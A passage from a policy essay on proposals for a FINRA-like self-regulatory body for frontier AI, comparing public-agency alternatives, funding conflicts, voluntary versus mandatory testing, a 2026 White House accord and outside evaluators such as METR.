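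California's Senate Bill 813, still pending when Thomas wrote in April, takes a related approach. A state commission would license "independent verification organizations", and AI companies that passed their checks would get some protection from liability. Thomas objects that AI companies would have no direct role in setting the standards. This may be an advantage, given how the NASD's members used their influence. Thomas also objects that participation would be voluntary, which is a more serious problem because a company that cuts corners could stay out.

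### A public regulator instead

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, would give SROs only a narrow role. An SRO might do specialized technical work, with public authorities responsible for the rest. Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws on the history of financial regulation and warns against a system that locks in benefits for a few established companies and their investors.

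Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare current policy to software that programmers keep patching instead of rebuilding. Congress never properly regulated the search engines, app stores and cloud services on which AI now depends, so a narrow law on frontier models would be one more patch. Since people reach AI through these services, an agency with authority over them could address harms that an SRO for developers would miss.

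Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give an agency all the advantages of an SRO by exempting it from civil-service pay limits, funding it through industry fees and letting it change rules quickly. In practice, Thomas argues, Congress does not pay civil servants $1 million a year, roughly what good AI engineers cost, and has never given a regulator all of these advantages together. OpenAI points to a partial precedent in CHIPS for America, the federal program that subsidizes chip factories, which received special powers to hire quickly and offer competitive pay. The program gives out money rather than regulating companies, but it shows that Congress will relax the hiring rules when it considers a program urgent enough.

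Distrust of politicians is another argument against an agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. The *Slaughter* decision makes the worry about White House control more reasonable. However, every SRO design here has a government supervisor, and a hostile administration could delay the SRO's rules or refuse to approve them. An independent board makes political interference harder but doesn't rule it out.

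### Objections to the FINRA model

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a body like FINRA could be reasonable but that its supporters have left the hardest parts undecided. Nguyen was the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards body.

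One concern about an AI regulator that depends on developers' fees is that it would resemble the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose investments they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. One proposed solution is to separate the work, so that industry could pay for shared testing equipment but no money from AI companies would influence the definition of a safe model. Thomas's proposed charge on computing power would not meet that standard, though it would weaken the link between any one developer and the regulator's income.

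A body that tested every company's unreleased models would have to protect secrets on a scale that FINRA never has. It would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. Google proposes giving the body's staff security clearances, which would help them handle secrets but would not make the body a less attractive target.

Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the public would trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examines the effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. Foreign governments may also be reluctant to accept standards from an American body funded by industry. Google suggests that countries agree to recognize each other's approvals, but other governments would have to trust the American tests before signing.

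Their most basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure a frontier model's safety well. Models soon reach top scores on existing tests, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can become outdated when the system changes. Hassabis would replace tests frequently, and Thomas would keep auditing developers after release. Both ideas would help, but an honest and well-funded SRO could still approve a dangerous model if its tests were poor.

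Other critics doubt that the SRO would be strict enough. Kahn recounts that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted" but labeled no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms that often sue brokers, found at least 13 brokers that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's client base may bias its count, but it is hard to explain why FINRA restricted no firms at all if the rule was working.

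### From voluntary to mandatory

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs research at the nonprofit LawZero, said he understood the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests, according to Kahn. But he wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" for making them mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

Under Hassabis's plan, mandatory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests are effective, but the plan gives no date and doesn't specify who would decide that they were good enough. A developer that opposed mandatory tests could delay them by continuing to find faults with the voluntary ones.

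Hoefer defends a gradual start by noting that brokers did not generally have to join an SRO until 1983. This history could equally support Bengio, since Congress had authorized the brokers' SRO in 1938. Hoefer also proposes that any mandatory system expire after five years unless Congress renews it. That would force lawmakers to review the system, though developers might put off expensive changes if they expected the rules to lapse.

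Some steps would not need Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met standards approved by CAISI. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, expects industry self-regulation to be a main form of AI governance in the near term. It also recommends using government purchases to reinforce self-regulation, and identifies antitrust law as the main limit on what companies can agree among themselves. Purchasing rules could also influence deployers, because many software companies want government contracts, but would not affect a company that sells only to private employers.

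### The White House Accord and outside evaluators

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord contained four commitments but no dates, and the companies agreed on dates in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to do the following by December 31:

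- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hire an external auditor; and
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.

Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a date faces no legal penalty under the accord. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still have no completed audit a year later.

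The companies also disagree about who should set the standards for auditors. Google wants established audit firms to check developers' procedures and its industry body to eventually set the standards. OpenAI wants CAISI to write standards for technical assessments and certify the people who do them. Anthropic suggests government licenses or ratings for evaluators. In important cases, highly rated evaluators would be assigned to developers at random, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. Anthropic would also let evaluators publish their conclusions, while Google would keep audit reports confidential. Until these disagreements are settled, two companies could both meet the December deadline with audits that have little in common.

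Anthropic and OpenAI have already given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their models, and Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's models for deception. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in July that developers grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time.

Outside tests may find problems that the company's own staff missed. But METR depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing, while FINRA can demand a broker's records.

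Neither the accord nor the evaluators' agreements bind ordinary deployers. They cover a signatory's own chatbot because the signatory develops the model behind it. The software company that sells the hiring agent and the employer that uses it have promised nothing under them.
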